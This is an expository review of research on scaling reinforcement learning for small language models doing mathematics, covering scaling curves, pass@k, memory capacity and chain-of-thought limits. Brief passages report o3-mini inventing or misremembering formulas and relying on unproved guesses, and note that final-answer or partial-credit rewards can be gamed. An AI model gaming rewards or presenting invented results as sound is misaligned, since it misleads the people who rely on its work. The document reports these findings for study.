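These results are mixed for the fixed-size reading. The 8-billion-parameter model was heading for a ceiling of about 65 per cent on contest-style problems, and more compute with the same recipe would hardly have raised that ceiling. But a better recipe raised it by several points without changing the model's size, so parameter count alone didn't set the limit. Scout's higher ceiling suggests that size matters too, and Scout passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. However, the two models differed in their pre-training, so the comparison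 doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### The same training on seven sizes of model

A cleaner comparison comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, who gave the same RL training to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. These come in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and share an architecture. The training used some 50,000 mathematics problems in order of increasing difficulty, and the test used 500 others from the same source. Instead of the score, Tan and colleagues tracked L, the share of test problems that the model failed:

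log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), where k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the starting level for a model of that size. The learning efficiency k determines how fast failures fall as compute grows. k rises with model size but can't exceed K, and a model with N₀ parameters has an efficiency of K/2.

To halve its failures, a model needs 2 to the power 1/k times as much compute, so small differences in k greatly change the amount required. For illustration, a k of 0.1 would require about a thousand times as much compute, and a k of 0.05 about a million times as much. In the experiments, k grew with every increase in model size, although the growth slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. For the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model at first outperformed the 72-billion one, because each of its steps used less compute and it could take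 more of them. Efficiencies fitted on models up to 32 billion parameters predicted the 72-billion model's performance well, and the same equation fitted Meta's Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

In this equation, L can keep falling towards zero. Taken literally, this implies that even the half-billion-parameter model would solve every test problem with enough training. Khatri and colleagues ran into the same error with their power law. Tan and colleagues' training runs covered the period of rapid improvement, when a straight line on logarithmic axes fits well and a ceiling would be hard to notice. Their results are good evidence that small models learn less from each unit of RL compute, but they can't show whether a small model would eventually catch up.

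Tan and colleagues also tested what happens when problems run short, by keeping the total amount of training fixed and varying how often each problem was repeated. With a total of 50,000 presentations, for example, a model could see 50,000 problems once each or 2,000 problems 25 times each. Repeating problems up to 25 times hardly lowered the final score. At 100 repeats, or only 500 problems in this example, the models had begun to overfit, meaning they improved on the practice problems at the expense of new ones.

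The gains stayed largely within mathematics. Scores rose on other mathematics tests, from primary-school sums to AIME, but barely changed on programming and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The gains on other mathematics tests offer some hope that practice on easier mathematics will help with harder mathematics. But research also requires searching the literature, running computations and judging which approach is worth a month's work. RL on contest problems doesn't train these skills, and since the gains didn't extend to logic puzzles, they may not extend to these skills either.

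### What RL compute buys

Ord argued in November 2025 that scaling RL compute is an inefficient way to improve performance compared with scaling test-time compute. He began with two plots from the o1 announcement, each covering about a hundredfold increase in compute. More RL raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while more reasoning at test time raised it from about 20 to 80. The RL line was therefore about half as steep, and because the compute axis is logarithmic, the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. Ord concluded that a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute gives the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in test-time compute.

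Ord's round number is somewhat high, but his broad comparison still holds. At 33 points per hundredfold, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 4,000 times the compute, and the slope of the o3 chart gives about 7,000. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, which fits his rule that ten times the RL compute has the same effect as three times the reasoning. He found the same gap between o3 and GPT-5, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 used ten times o3's RL compute, which is an assumption.

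A plausible reason for the low return is that RL gives a model much less information than pre-training does. In pre-training, a model learns something from every token of text, but in RL it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

Ord's next step is much less secure. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times more pre-training compute than the last. Ord estimated that a gain of that size would take 1,000 times as much test-time compute, and therefore a million times as much RL. One of his two sources for the 1,000-fold figure was Jones's work on Hex. But Jones found a fifteenfold saving in search for each tenfold increase in training, which compounds to only about 225-fold for a hundredfold increase. By Ord's own rule, 225 times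 as much test-time compute would take about 50,000 times as much RL, which is still enormous but only a twentieth of his estimate.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that test-time compute is often more cost-effective for tasks a model can already do, but it raises several objections to the rest of the argument. The slopes come from a handful of points on charts with no numbers on their axes. They also describe an early method that OpenAI had little reason to make efficient, because RL was then a tiny part of the cost. A better recipe can change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe's slope was more than twice as steep as an older one's, although they used much less compute than o1 or o3.

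The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, which cost roughly a third as much despite its higher price per token. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because smaller models come to match older, larger ones.

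These objections cast more doubt on the figure of 10,000 than on diminishing returns. A better recipe can make the curve steeper, but each further gain still takes a multiple of the compute already used. Better methods and longer reasoning could also explain the later results of frontier systems on open problems, so those results don't settle the question.

### Running out of problems and of budget

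A model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts earn the same reward, so the easier problems stop being useful as it improves. Khatri and colleagues' training recipe permanently drops any problem that the model solves in at least 90% of attempts. Continued training therefore needs new problems, and Epoch AI doubted that developers could find, write or generate enough varied ones to keep scaling.

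Training repeatedly on the same problems helps for a while. In the Qwen experiments, 25 repeats did no harm, but 100 did. One pass through the 53,000 problems took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours went through them about ten times, well within the safe range. A run a hundred times longer would go through the same problems about 1,000 times, far more than the number that did harm.

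The other limit is the budget. From o1 to o3, RL compute grew tenfold in a few months, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI pointed out that RL could keep growing faster only while it was a small part of the total. A tenfold increase in RL raises the total by 9 per cent when RL is 1 per cent of it, but multiplies the total by 5.5 when RL uses as much compute as pre-training. In July 2025 the AI company xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had already used as much compute for RL as for pre-training, and Ord thought that the other leading laboratories were not far behind. Experiments also use compute. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues accounted for at most a quarter of their GPU-hours.

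The compute budget is much less of an obstacle for a small model than for the scaled recipe, in which every step of RL takes more compute as the model grows. Pre-training a 4-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI put the largest training runs above 10²⁶. A laboratory that used that much compute on RL for the small model could use 500 times the model's entire pre-training compute. The small model would probably approach its performance asymptote, or the laboratory would run out of useful problems, long before reaching that limit.

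### Problems on which the model scores zero

A fitted curve can forecast how a stable recipe will do on more problems like those in its test set. It can also show when a run is close to its ceiling, which saves a laboratory a lot of money. The forecast becomes less reliable when the problems change, even from one set of contest problems to another. Khatri and colleagues found that in some runs with small batches, scores on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on outside tests had stalled.

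An average score also doesn't show which problems a model can solve. Suppose two models each score 60 per cent on a hundred problems, which puts them at the same point on a training curve. The first solves the same 60 problems every time and never solves the remaining 40. The second has a 60 per cent chance of solving each problem, so it would solve nearly all of them with a few more attempts.

Suppose a model scores zero on 1,000 research problems with 16 attempts at each, or 16,000 attempts in total. A model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts would also score zero nearly half the time, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from a model that could never succeed. RL would have successes to reinforce only in the first model. Even there, learning would be very slow, since all 46,000 attempts in Phi-4-reasoning's RL run would have included about two successes.

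Fitting the S-shaped equation to research scores that are all zero can't determine the asymptote. An asymptote of zero fits perfectly, but so does an asymptote of 60 per cent with an exponent of 1 and a midpoint of a billion GPU-hours, because that curve would have reached only 0.006 per cent after 100,000 GPU-hours. Contest scores can't be used to choose between these curves, since nobody knows how the midpoint for research problems relates to the midpoint for AIME. A developer could learn more from problems of intermediate difficulty, which the model solves occasionally. If training on these turned some of the zeros into rare successes, the developer could then fit the equation to the research scores.

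## Does reinforcement learning give a small model abilities it did not have?

RL rewards attempts that a model has already produced. It can therefore make occasional success regular, but it is less clear how it could bring about the first success. Since 2025 researchers have argued over whether RL extends what a model can do or only makes its existing successes more frequent, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, called the debate unresolved. For small models, most of the evidence suggests that RL only makes existing successes more frequent. In the clearest cases where small models learned to solve problems that had been beyond them, training also used solutions written by another model.

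### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure in this debate is pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

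pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The score on a whole test is the average of this figure over all its problems, and pass@1 is the ordinary score.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of solving the problem is about 63 per cent. With 100 attempts, it is only about 1 per cent. If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts, but for any other p it approaches 100 per cent as k grows. At very large k, the measure therefore effectively counts the problems that the model has any chance of solving.

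Researchers don't know p, so they generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of the possible groups of k attempts include at least one correct attempt. The base model in the coat example got two of its eight attempts right. Eight attempts can form 70 different groups of four, and 15 of those groups contain only wrong answers, so the model's pass@4 is 55/70, or 79 per cent.

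### Why a problem with no successes teaches nothing

A model learns nothing through RL from problems on which every attempt fails, because no attempt scores above the group's average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model would have to learn from these problems to solve ones it currently can't.

Very rare successes are almost as unhelpful. If p is 1 in 10,000 and each group has 16 attempts, only about one group in 625 contains a success. *CoScale-RL* estimates that a model that solves a problem 0.1 per cent of the time may need 10,000 or more attempts per update to learn stably from it.

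The review also cites a formal result by Davis and Recht, which implies that no method of this kind can make progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. But a language model usually gives every possible token some probability, so p is rarely exactly zero, though it may be so small that no practical number of attempts would produce a correct answer. The model also uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem can raise the success rate on another. Much of the dispute is about how far this effect extends.

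### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their RL-trained versions, giving both the same number of attempts at each problem. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, tested on six sets of mathematics problems ranging from primary-school sums to AIME. Each model had 128 attempts per problem on most sets and 1,024 on the hardest. The RL-trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

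These models came from other groups, so Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on the 7-billion-parameter model, with 2,000 competition problems and eight attempts at each. They tested it on 821 new problems from the same source and on MATH-500:

| RL steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
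| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and hardly changed pass@256, which fell mostly after that. By step 450 the model had gone through the 2,000 problems about 29 times, slightly more than the 25 repeats that did no harm in experiments by Tan and colleagues. Overfitting may therefore explain part of the decline, but it can't easily explain all of it, because pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2 to 64.3 per cent.

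A model can get worse at solving some problems while its average score rises. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20 per cent of its attempts and another in 1 per cent. Training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to 0.1 per cent. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5 to 45 per cent, while average pass@256 falls from 96 to 61 per cent. The second rate can fall because an update that makes the sampled successes more probable takes probability away from everything else, including correct solutions that the model did not produce in that batch.

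Two later experiments fit this pattern, though neither is strong evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested 29 primary-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after RL, and its base model solved each within 64 attempts. Problems that easy are a poor test for new abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent, which would be a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

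### How much of it is guesswork?

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get the right answer to about 64 per cent of the problems within 1,024 attempts at each. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. A 7-billion-parameter model that had no RL on such problems reached a pass@k of 100 per cent on this set with 8,192 attempts per problem.

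Dragoi and colleagues propose counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. They tested a model on five kinds of problem that differed from the training examples. Before RL, it solved 15 per cent of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1 per cent in at least four-fifths. After a common form of RL, the figures were 23 and 12 per cent. This large gain in reliability matters a great deal to someone who asks a question once, but less when a verifier can check thousands of attempts to find one correct proof.

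Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. On the remaining 18 of 30, the base model still overtook the RL-trained one. They then read the solutions to the hardest of these problems. The base model had reached the right answer on seven of them. Five of the seven had at least one sound solution, one had none, and one was unclear. The base models also caught up on programming tasks, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) likewise reports that valid reasoning supported most correct answers in a manually checked random sample.

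A much larger check suggested the opposite. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. There were too many solutions for them to read, so an 8-billion-parameter model judged each one several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, which is slightly too large to count as small here, with an RL-trained version. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended. On easier sets, RL made little difference to how many problems were solved with correct reasoning.

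The AIME result suggests that ordinary pass@k overstates the ability of base models, at least on hard problems with short answers. It doesn't show that RL created a new ability. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the base model will almost certainly fail in 1,024 attempts and the trained model will almost certainly succeed, but the base model could have solved the problem with enough attempts. Wen and colleagues also argue mathematically that RL favours correct reasoning, but their argument assumes that each group of attempts contains both successes and failures, so it doesn't apply to problems that the model always fails.

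### Training for longer and sampling more widely

ProRL argued that earlier experiments may have stopped too soon, and that prolonged training could extend a model's reasoning. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for thousands of RL steps on a mixture of tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

ProRL's gains eventually levelled off too. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, took a ProRL model after 3,000 steps and continued its training in two ways. One run kept the usual 16 attempts per problem, and the other used 512. Their reasoning was that a larger group is more likely to include the rare correct solutions, so an update is less likely to suppress them by accident. The average mathematics scores were:

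| Training | Extra attempts | Hours on 64 H100 chips | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 61.69 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 |

Training with larger groups used the compute better, so the training method caused part of the plateau. But 20 million attempts, over about 11,000 GPU-hours, raised the score by only 1.3 points. On some tests neither method brought consistent gains, and Liu and colleagues suspected that even 512 attempts were too few for the harder problems. These scores also don't show whether the model solved anything that its original base model couldn't.

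The 2,000 extra steps in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* had a bigger effect. Accuracy had seemed to level off at 30 per cent, but it rose to 41 per cent with a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). An apparent plateau in a short run is therefore weak evidence of a limit.

Some of the strongest claims for new abilities come from outside mathematics. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that did better in two attempts than its base model, which isn't small, did in sixteen. Searching involves many rounds of action and feedback, so a model may have more to learn from RL there. But sixteen attempts are too few to show that the ability is new, because the base models in the experiments by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with their RL-trained versions.

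### A few decisions that change the whole solution

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) suggests that the choice between "new" and "already there" is too simple. Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied a base model with 4 billion parameters whose average score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent after RL. They had the base model write the solutions, but replaced its most probable next token with the RL-trained model's wherever the two differed. These replacements, at about 4 per cent of positions, raised the score to 18.4 per cent, producing nine-tenths of the gain from RL.

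One of these tokens was the opening word, which was usually "Alright" in the RL-trained model's solutions. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2 per cent, and the rest of the gain came from later tokens. Solutions became almost twice as long, since each inserted token changed what the base model wrote next. So the base model already had most of the skill needed to write these solutions, but it often failed to choose a productive direction.

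Zhang and colleagues also tested whether just making the base model's most probable solutions more frequent would have the same effect. Their method aimed to raise the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power, so that a solution twice as probable as another would become sixteen times as probable. This helped a little on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. It also produced more unfinished answers, which may have lowered its scores. RL does more than amplify probable solutions, because it rewards solutions for being correct.

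The mixed method solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the RL-trained model. It needs more compute per attempt because both models run at every step, but the result suggests that a model can gain accuracy while losing less variety. A training method that achieved this would avoid one of the main drawbacks of RL, though it would still need some successes to start from.

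### Ways round the missing signal

The most direct remedy is to show the model some solutions. In one *CoScale-RL* experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed all 4,096 attempts at an AIME problem. The researchers trained it on 50 correct solutions written by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with about 20 times as many parameters, and it then solved the problem in 7 of 512 attempts. That was enough for RL to work, and after 50 steps the model succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. After another 80 steps on eight variants with different numbers, it solved those at a similar rate, so it hadn't just memorised the original answer.

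The main experiment, on the model with 0.5 billion parameters, also relied on written solutions. It covered only combinatorics and probability. Problems counted as unsolvable if the model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, so they could include some that it occasionally solved. On 200 held-out problems, RL alone raised the score from 2.6 to 3.5 per cent, while the full method raised it to 14.2 per cent. On olympiad problems, the full method reached only 1.3 per cent. These results show that a very small model can learn much more than ordinary RL teaches it, but much of the new information came from a larger model.

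A graded curriculum chooses problems near the limit of the model's ability. Cai and colleagues gave five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 256 attempts at each problem and sorted the problems by how soon the first success came. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran RL on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Average pass@256 on AIME and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Very few teacher solutions were apparently enough, but the method combined them with the curriculum, so the result doesn't show what the curriculum could have done alone.

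A trainer can make a hard problem temporarily easier by giving the model the first steps of the solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model finds each with probability 1 in 10. It will find all ten about once in 10 billion attempts. If the trainer supplies the first nine steps, the model succeeds about once in ten attempts, and RL can make that last step reliable. The trainer then supplies only eight steps, then seven, and so on until the model can write the whole solution. Cai and colleagues describe work of this kind as a reverse curriculum, because training starts from the end of the reasoning.

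Partial credit has a similar purpose. If two of eight failed proofs establish a useful lemma and earn 0.5 each, the average reward is 0.125, so those two get weights of +0.375 and the other six get −0.125. The model can then learn from the failed proofs, although it may learn to prove the lemma and stop there.

A trainer can also generate easier variants of a problem, for example by choosing smaller numbers, adding an assumption or asking for a special case. If the model solves some of these, the methods it learns may carry over to the original. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on such variants.

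### When the initial success rate is close to zero

Making a model more reliable can let it solve research problems even if it gains no new ability. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a 4-billion-parameter model finds each with probability 1 in 10, independently of the others. It would find the whole proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, this would take about 8 × 10³³ FLOP, tens of millions of times more than the largest training runs. If RL on easier problems raised the chance for each step to 1 in 2, the model would find the proof about once in a million attempts. This would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute needed to pre-train the model on 8 trillion tokens. One success would be enough if Lean checked the attempts, and Lean would not accept a lucky guess at a final number as a proof.

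The calculation changes if one of the 20 steps requires an idea the model almost never produces. Suppose the chance of that step is 1 in a trillion. Even if RL made the other 19 steps certain, the model would need about a trillion attempts to find the proof. RL could reinforce the rare idea only after the model had produced it or practice on related problems had made it less rare.

Most of the remedies are also harder to apply to an open problem. There is no known solution to take worked examples or hints from. If a larger model supplies one, the small model may learn the proof, but the larger model has done the research. Lean can check a lemma for partial credit, but not whether the lemma brings the full proof any closer. Easier variants are more promising because they need no stored solution, only a correct formal statement and some successful attempts. They may still leave out the main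 difficulty, since mathematicians solved special cases of many open problems long ago without finding a way to the general result.

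## What does a small parameter count limit?

A small model might fail to complete a proof for three reasons, each with a different remedy. The hard step may depend on a theorem the model never stored, which a library can supply. The step may also take more computation than the model does in writing a single token, in which case writing out more steps can supply it. Even a model that can find every step may make a mistake somewhere in a long argument, but checking can catch it. The lowest loss a model of fixed size can reach doesn't distinguish between these problems.

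### How much a model can store

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much information models store by training them on biographies of up to 10 million imaginary people. The biographies gave details such as birth date, birth city, university and employer, each picked at random from a fixed list. A model can't work out a randomly picked birth city from the rest of the biography, so a model that gives it correctly must have stored it. There were 200 possible cities, so identifying one takes log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of one half is one bit short, so it has stored 6.6 bits. One person's details come to 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

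The models had between 1 million and 0.5 billion parameters and were trained on each fact about 1,000 times, usually in varied wording. At best, they stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3, whatever their depth or width. With only 100 exposures to each fact, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

If the ratio also holds for larger models, one with 4 billion parameters can store about 8 billion bits, or 1 gigabyte. That would be enough for a large library of mathematics books, but not for the research literature. Allen-Zhu and Li guessed that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20 billion words together, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is at most 0.7 bits per word. At that rate, 10,000 mathematics books of 150,000 words each would contain about 1 billion bits, an eighth of the model's capacity. Three million papers of 8,000 words each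 would contain about 17 billion bits, about twice what the model can hold.

This comparison is rough. The rate of 0.7 bits per word is a guess about general text, and a theorem with all its conditions may contain much more information per word. The model also has to store English, other subjects and the ability to reason in the same parameters. On the other hand, random birthdays are the worst case for storage because they have to be memorized, while a model doesn't have to store a lemma it can derive.

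A model may also see an obscure lemma too few times to store it, since the lemma may appear in only one or two papers. Allen-Zhu and Li found that irrelevant text makes this problem much worse. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the junk reduced it by a factor of only 1.3. A developer can use compute to increase exposure by having another model reword the useful text many times, which hardly reduced capacity in the experiments. Showing our 4-billion-parameter model the whole library 1,000 times would take about 2 trillion tokens, a quarter of an 8-trillion-token training run. Once the model is full, however, more training probably won't let it store more.

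Newer small models don't seem to have escaped this limit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models of known size on facts such as the founding years of obscure institutions. Recall rose with the logarithm of the total number of parameters, and newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. The test is coarse, and its estimates of a model's size can be wrong by a factor of three. Li also dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed, so some of the correlation between recall and size comes from how the questions were chosen.

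### What fits between one token and the next

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that compute each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, so the number of layers limits how many operations the network can perform in sequence to compute a token. For example, evaluating 3 × (2 + (8 − (1 + 4))) means computing 1 + 4 = 5, then 8 − 5 = 3, then 2 + 3 = 5, and finally 3 × 5 = 15. A model may get this one right immediately, but expressions can be arbitrarily long, while the number of layers stays the same.

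*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly evaluate all such expressions unless its width grows faster than any power of their length. The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime number and rests on a conjecture that most specialists believe. If the model can write out intermediate lines, five layers and a fixed width are enough for expressions of any length. It writes 3 × (2 + (8 − 5)), then 3 × (2 + 3), then 3 × 5, and finally 15. Each line takes one easy operation and some copying, and the model reads what it has written before it continues, so it can reuse the same five layers.

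Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how this power grows with the number of written steps. For a problem of n tokens, a number of steps proportional to log n adds little. About n steps let a transformer imitate any machine with a fixed number of internal states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In their construction, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one change to the tape and one movement along it. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the past movements to find its position, then looks for the last token that changed the symbol there.

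The construction needs a slightly unusual transformer. But *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), includes a newer proof that transformers with standard attention can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

A small parameter count therefore puts no absolute limit on what a model can compute by writing. A small transformer could imitate a short program that lists every possible Lean proof in order of length and checks each one. This would eventually prove any provable theorem, but even for proofs of only 100 characters, in an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ candidates, far too many to check. A useful model has to choose promising steps, and the theorems above don't address how well a small model can do that.

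### Why training may not find what is possible

In these proofs, the mathematicians choose the parameters themselves. Training has to find suitable parameters through many small adjustments, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their constructions don't show that training can find them.

A small model can sometimes learn to solve problems step by step. Feng and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with roughly 2 million parameters on a million worked examples of each of four tasks, including arithmetic and systems of linear equations. It learned all four almost perfectly. Models trained to answer without intermediate steps mostly scored below 60 per cent, even with more layers. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18, so it had learned something more general than its examples.

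Training that rewards only the final answer is more fragile. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle in which a model sees the links of two chains in scrambled order, gets a starting point and has to name the end of its chain. A single-layer transformer can do this by writing down one link after another. The paper proves that, for a simplified transformer, RL finds this method if enough of the training puzzles start near the end of a chain, and that the model then also solves puzzles with more steps. Without such easy puzzles, a model with the same size and theoretical ability hardly changes its behaviour, even after exponentially long training. A small model trained on an open problem with no easier versions could likewise fail to improve.

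Size may also affect how easily a model learns to use written steps. In one of the few direct comparisons, *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on only 29 of R1's solutions brought out substantial reasoning in a model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. Small models may just need more examples, since those in *CoScale-RL* learned from a larger model's solutions. But more examples don't always work. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), written steps helped transformers learn several artificial tasks, such as sorting, but not the hardest one.

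A larger model may also do in one token what a small model has to spell out over many. This is often practical for the small model, since each of its tokens takes far less compute. Almost any step in algebra breaks down into smaller ones, but it is much harder to write instructions for recognizing that an unfamiliar sum resembles something from another field. Extra tokens may not help a model that misses the resemblance.

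### Errors over a long argument

Spelling everything out makes an argument longer and creates more opportunities for error. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 100 steps right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The chance depends very strongly on the accuracy of each step:

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps all correct | 1,000 steps all correct |
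|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

A small model can be extremely accurate at routine work. The hardest sets of equations that Feng and colleagues used took about 500 tokens to solve. A model that gets 99 per cent of such solutions entirely right can make only about one error in 50,000 tokens. Real proofs also contain unfamiliar steps, and the model's accuracy on those matters most.

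Checking each step makes a model much more likely to complete a long chain of reasoning. If a perfect checker examines each step as the model writes it, and the model can retry a failed step once, the step goes wrong only if both tries fail. With a 1 per cent error rate per try, that happens once in 10,000 steps, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37 to 99 per cent. If the checker catches only nine errors in ten and never rejects a correct step, the chance is still about 90 per cent.

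When the proof is checked also matters. If the checker only checks the finished proof, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time needs about 23,000 attempts, on average, to produce a correct 1,000-step proof. If it checks each step and the model retries until that step is right, the same proof takes about 1,010 single-step attempts on average. Lean can check proofs in small pieces and report where one fails, although it can't determine whether a valid step helps complete the proof.

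The calculation assumes that a second try is independent of the first. A model that misremembers a theorem may repeat the mistake on every try and approve it when checking its own work. The essay *Does Reasoning Require Scale?* (2026) argues that small models can reason but "have no idea when they're wrong", although it offers no measurements to support this. If that is true, small models need an outside checker more than large ones do.

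### What mathematicians saw in o3-mini's reasoning

*Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, June 2025) examines these weaknesses in advanced mathematics in detail. It presents 14 mathematicians' judgments of 29 reasoning traces from o3-mini, the unedited text that the model wrote while working on FrontierMath problems. OpenAI sold o3-mini as a small model but didn't publish its parameter count, which may be far more than 30 billion. Thirteen traces ended in a correct answer, but this isn't a reliable success rate because OpenAI ran the test and supplied only some of the traces.

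The mathematicians all considered the model extremely knowledgeable. It often found the relevant theorem even when the problem's author had disguised the technique, and it scored at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results on about two-thirds of the traces. It also tried quick experiments and wrote code to test its ideas.

Its recall of details was much worse. About three-quarters of the traces contained invented or misremembered material, often terms and formulas. One mathematician noted that the model could name a formula but left gaps where it couldn't remember the contents. It also tended to guess a pattern and use it without proof. In one case it reached the right answer from a correct guess that it had never tried to prove. Another mathematician watched it try a handful of favourite ideas and then make no real progress.

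Limited storage might explain why o3-mini recognizes theorems well but recalls them poorly, since a theorem's name and rough use take fewer bits to store than its exact statement. But Ho and colleagues didn't compare o3-mini with a larger model, so they couldn't tell how much of this was due to size. The unproved guesses may have more to do with training, since RL on final answers rewards lucky guesses too. The study is more than a year old, and newer training methods may have fixed some of these faults.

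### How far a library can replace memory

If a model mainly struggles to recall exact statements, it can look them up. On his blog, Sean Goedecke calls this idea a "cognitive core", a small model that reasons well and gets its facts from search. He argues that adding a short summary from a search takes far fewer resources than relying on a model to know everything. One of the mathematicians in the o3-mini study thought that searching Google and online papers would help a lot. But search has to work reliably, and o3-mini tried to open web addresses that didn't exist.

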